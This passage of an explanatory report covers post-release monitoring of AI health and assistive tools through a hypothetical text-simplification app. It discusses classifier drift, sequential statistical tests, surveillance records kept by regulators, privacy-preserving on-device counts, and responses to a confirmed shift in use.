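The sensitivity and specificity hold only while new requests resemble the ones staff checked. Suppose students start using PlainPost to simplify biology notes, and the classifier often mistakes these requests for questions about test results. Its specificity drops to 90%, and it now flags 16% of requests. With the old specificity, the formula gives a true share of 14.7%, and the maker would conclude that out-of-scope use had grown by more than half. With the correct value of 90%, the formula gives 8.6%, slightly less than before.

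Staff therefore need to check a fresh sample of requests whenever the users change. The sample should include requests that the classifier did not flag, because any it missed will be among those. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar checks for "AI judges", models that grade another model's output. It proposes that clinicians review random unflagged cases without seeing the judge's verdict, and that they keep reviewing new cases alongside a fixed reference set.

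They also show why a high rate of agreement with clinicians proves little. In their constructed example, a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes, but misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. The judge has caught 45 unsafe notes if there were 50 in total, but none if there were only five.

A classifier can also change while the users stay the same. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. A maker that uses a language model to flag requests should therefore check a new sample by hand after every change to the model or its instructions.

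Replacing the old sample leaves the maker without a fixed baseline for measuring change, a drawback the MHRA workshop discussed in connection with benchmarks. Scoring both samples for a while would show how much of any change comes from the sample itself.

### Testing for change without too many false alarms

Failure rates and flagged shares vary from week to week by chance, so the maker needs a rule for deciding which changes are real. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that checks on clinical AI are mostly manual, sporadic and late. They propose formal statistical tests that compare data from before and after release. The tests address four questions:

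1. Have the inputs changed, for example because the patients are older?
2. Has the link between inputs and outcomes changed, for example because a new variant of a disease causes different symptoms?
3. Has performance fallen by more than a margin that the maker or hospital set beforehand?
4. Has the pattern of correct and incorrect results changed across kinds of patient?

The last test can raise an alarm even if average performance is stable, so it could catch PlainPost's problem. It would need some feature that distinguishes the original users, such as how often they have text read aloud. But it compares the whole mix of users and errors, so it would also raise an alarm if many new people joined, even if the app worked as well as before for everyone. After an alarm, the maker still has to compare failure rates within each group.

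Each test limits the rate of false alarms, usually to 5%. In a permutation test, for example, the analyst measures the difference between the old and new records, then shuffles the "old" and "new" tags at random perhaps 1,000 times and measures the difference again each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. The test can also miss a real change, especially when the change is small or there are few records.

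The 5% limit applies to a single test. A maker that ran an independent test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, explain a sequential test that avoids this. A classifier predicts from each new record which of two groups it belongs to, and the analyst keeps a running score:

score = product, over all records so far, of (share of all records in the record's true group ÷ probability the classifier gave to that group)

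If the groups differ, the classifier's predictions improve and the score shrinks. Otherwise, the classifier has nothing to learn from and the score tends to stay high. The analyst declares a difference once the score falls to 0.05. When there is no real difference, the chance that the score ever falls that low is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

Checking whether a result was right is often the most expensive part of monitoring. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that need few labels (records for which somebody has established the correct answer), but do not say how many would be enough. In simulations by Li, Kadambi and colleagues (2023), reported in *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing*, software needed about 109 labels on average to detect a small difference between two equally common groups when it chose which records to label, compared with 451 when it picked them at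 random. False alarms stayed below 5%.

Each label in that experiment showed which group a record belonged to, not whether a model had been right, so 109 is not a target for clinical checks. The result may be more relevant to assistive products, where the label that is hard to get can be whether a user is disabled. A maker that wanted to know whether people with aphasia used its app differently might have to ask far fewer users about their health.

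The number of checks needed to detect the rise in failures from 4% to 12% depends mainly on whose requests the maker samples. If staff check 80 requests from people with aphasia and raise an alarm at seven or more failures, they will detect the rise about 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If they sample from all users, they will need to check about 1,600 requests to include 80 from people with aphasia.

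Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to models that make predictions, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. They exclude generative models, whose output varies and often has no single correct answer. The proposal therefore does not cover clinical assistants, AI scribes or an app like PlainPost.

### How much monitoring takes place

The law requires makers of medical devices to monitor them after release, but public records contain little evidence of how they do it. A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a publicly disclosed plan for surveillance after release. The review covered 692 devices and, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, relied on the makers' public summaries, which may leave out plans that exist.

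Newer summaries are no more informative. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined 519 summaries published from 2021 to 2025 and found evidence of "traceability" in 43 of them, or 8.3%. This category is broader than a surveillance plan because it includes logging and quality control as well as continuous evaluation. They had already excluded 586 summaries with no relevant evidence, and including them lowers the share to 3.9%.

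*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that six Canadian hospitals run on their own computers. It records clinicians' feedback with the version of the model they were using, so a hospital can see whether errors increased after an update. For language models, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring general capabilities, such as summarising, instead of treating every task as a separate product. This could reveal a fault that affects many tasks, but it might miss a change in the model's purpose if the model summarised equally well for the new one.

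It is less clear whether monitoring improves outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found much more evidence that monitoring tools detect technical changes than that they help staff or organisations. Many companies' accounts of monitoring generative AI included no evaluation. One vendor reported that more than 4,000 teams used its product, which shows that the product is widely used but not that it improves outcomes.

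### What monitoring reveals about disabled users

A log of PlainPost requests would reveal who has trouble with language, just as a register of users would. It would also contain their letters, which might include bank statements, hospital results and news from relatives who never consented to the logging. A screen reader's log could include everything on the screen. Checking whether disabled users are worse off requires identifying them, so this kind of monitoring tends to need the most sensitive data. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and the separation of records between organisations limit monitoring, but do not propose a solution.

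Counting requests on the phone itself exposes the least user data. The phone could sort requests into broad categories, delete the text and send PlainPost's maker only weekly totals. It could also add deliberate errors, for example by reporting whether it has handled an out-of-scope request but giving the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A single report would then reveal little about the phone's owner, but the maker could still estimate the share of phones that had handled such a request, using the formula for an imperfect classifier with sensitivity and specificity both set to 75%. With reports from 100,000 phones, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, leaving aside any mistakes the phones make in sorting requests.

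With 500 phones, the margin grows to about eight points, nearly as large as a true share of 9%. The deliberate errors that protect everyone's privacy therefore make small groups of disabled users the hardest to monitor. A phone also must not draw a new random error every week for the same fact, or the maker could average its reports and work out the truth.

Nobody can tell from the counts whether the classifier put requests in the right categories, because nobody sees the text. To find out, the maker could ask some users to share a few requests, let them read and edit each one before sending it, and delete the text after checking it. The consent form has to work for people with aphasia. People with something private to hide will tend to refuse, as will people who know the maker forbids what they use the app for. A sample of volunteers is therefore a reasonable way to measure the classifier's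 errors on ordinary requests, but a poor way to find misuse.

Users, carers or therapists could report problems to a regulator or a disability organisation, much as doctors report the side effects of drugs, without the maker having to collect logs. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that statistical tests alone leave out how people work with an AI system, and cites the example of a study in Thai clinics of how software for detecting eye disease affected nurses' decisions. A therapist could similarly notice that patients had stopped trying to read their own letters, which a counter on the phone would not record.

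American evidence suggests that existing reporting systems monitor AI poorly. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices, and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The reports did not cover some of the main risks of AI, such as training data that poorly represent the patients. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices had reported adverse events. The low figure could mean that the devices are safe, or that people did not recognise the harm or connect it with the software.

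PlainPost's maker could use on-device counts for everyone, correct them with a small consenting sample, and keep an outside channel open for reporting harms it did not anticipate. None of these methods would reliably catch an attacker, who can alter the phone's counts and will not volunteer samples, so the maker still needs limits on what the app can do.

### Responding to a confirmed shift

The maker should check each alarm by hand before changing anything. Once the maker has confirmed a shift, it has four main options.

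| Response | When it fits | What PlainPost's maker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Revalidate | The new use may be helpful, but nobody has tested it | Test the app on office documents, and again with people who have aphasia |
| Restrict | The new use is dangerous, or the app failed its tests | Stop drafting replies to banks until the user confirms on a trusted device |
| Split the product | Two groups need different things | Keep short sentences in the original app and sell a denser version to offices |
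| Adopt the new use openly | Tests support it, and the maker has any approval it needs | Add office workers to the stated users and publish failure rates for each group |

Revalidation is usually the best first step because it can show which of the other responses makes sense. It takes time, though, so a serious danger may justify a temporary restriction while the tests run. That restriction should be as narrow as possible. For example, if thieves are using PlainPost to write to banks, the maker can add a check for those letters without stopping someone with aphasia from answering a hospital.

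Splitting the product protects the original users from updates that suit the majority, but the maker must pay for two versions, and the smaller one may fall behind. Openly adopting the new use avoids that cost and could bring in money for improvements. It also makes people with aphasia easier to neglect, so the maker should keep publishing a separate failure rate for them.

The maker should decide which results will trigger each response before it sees them, when it has less to lose from an inconvenient rule. Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought that a move from professionals to lay users, or from adults to children, would probably require a new assessment. They also wanted makers to track the combined effect of small changes.

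The quickest remedy for the original users whose failure rate has tripled may be to restore the version that worked for them. The workshop's delegates warned that going back can be hard, because other systems and people's habits have changed in the meantime. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that switching off a faulty check may remove a safeguard, so the maker should test the fallback first. PlainPost's maker would have to keep the old version working on current phones and test it regularly with people who have aphasia, before needing to rely on it.
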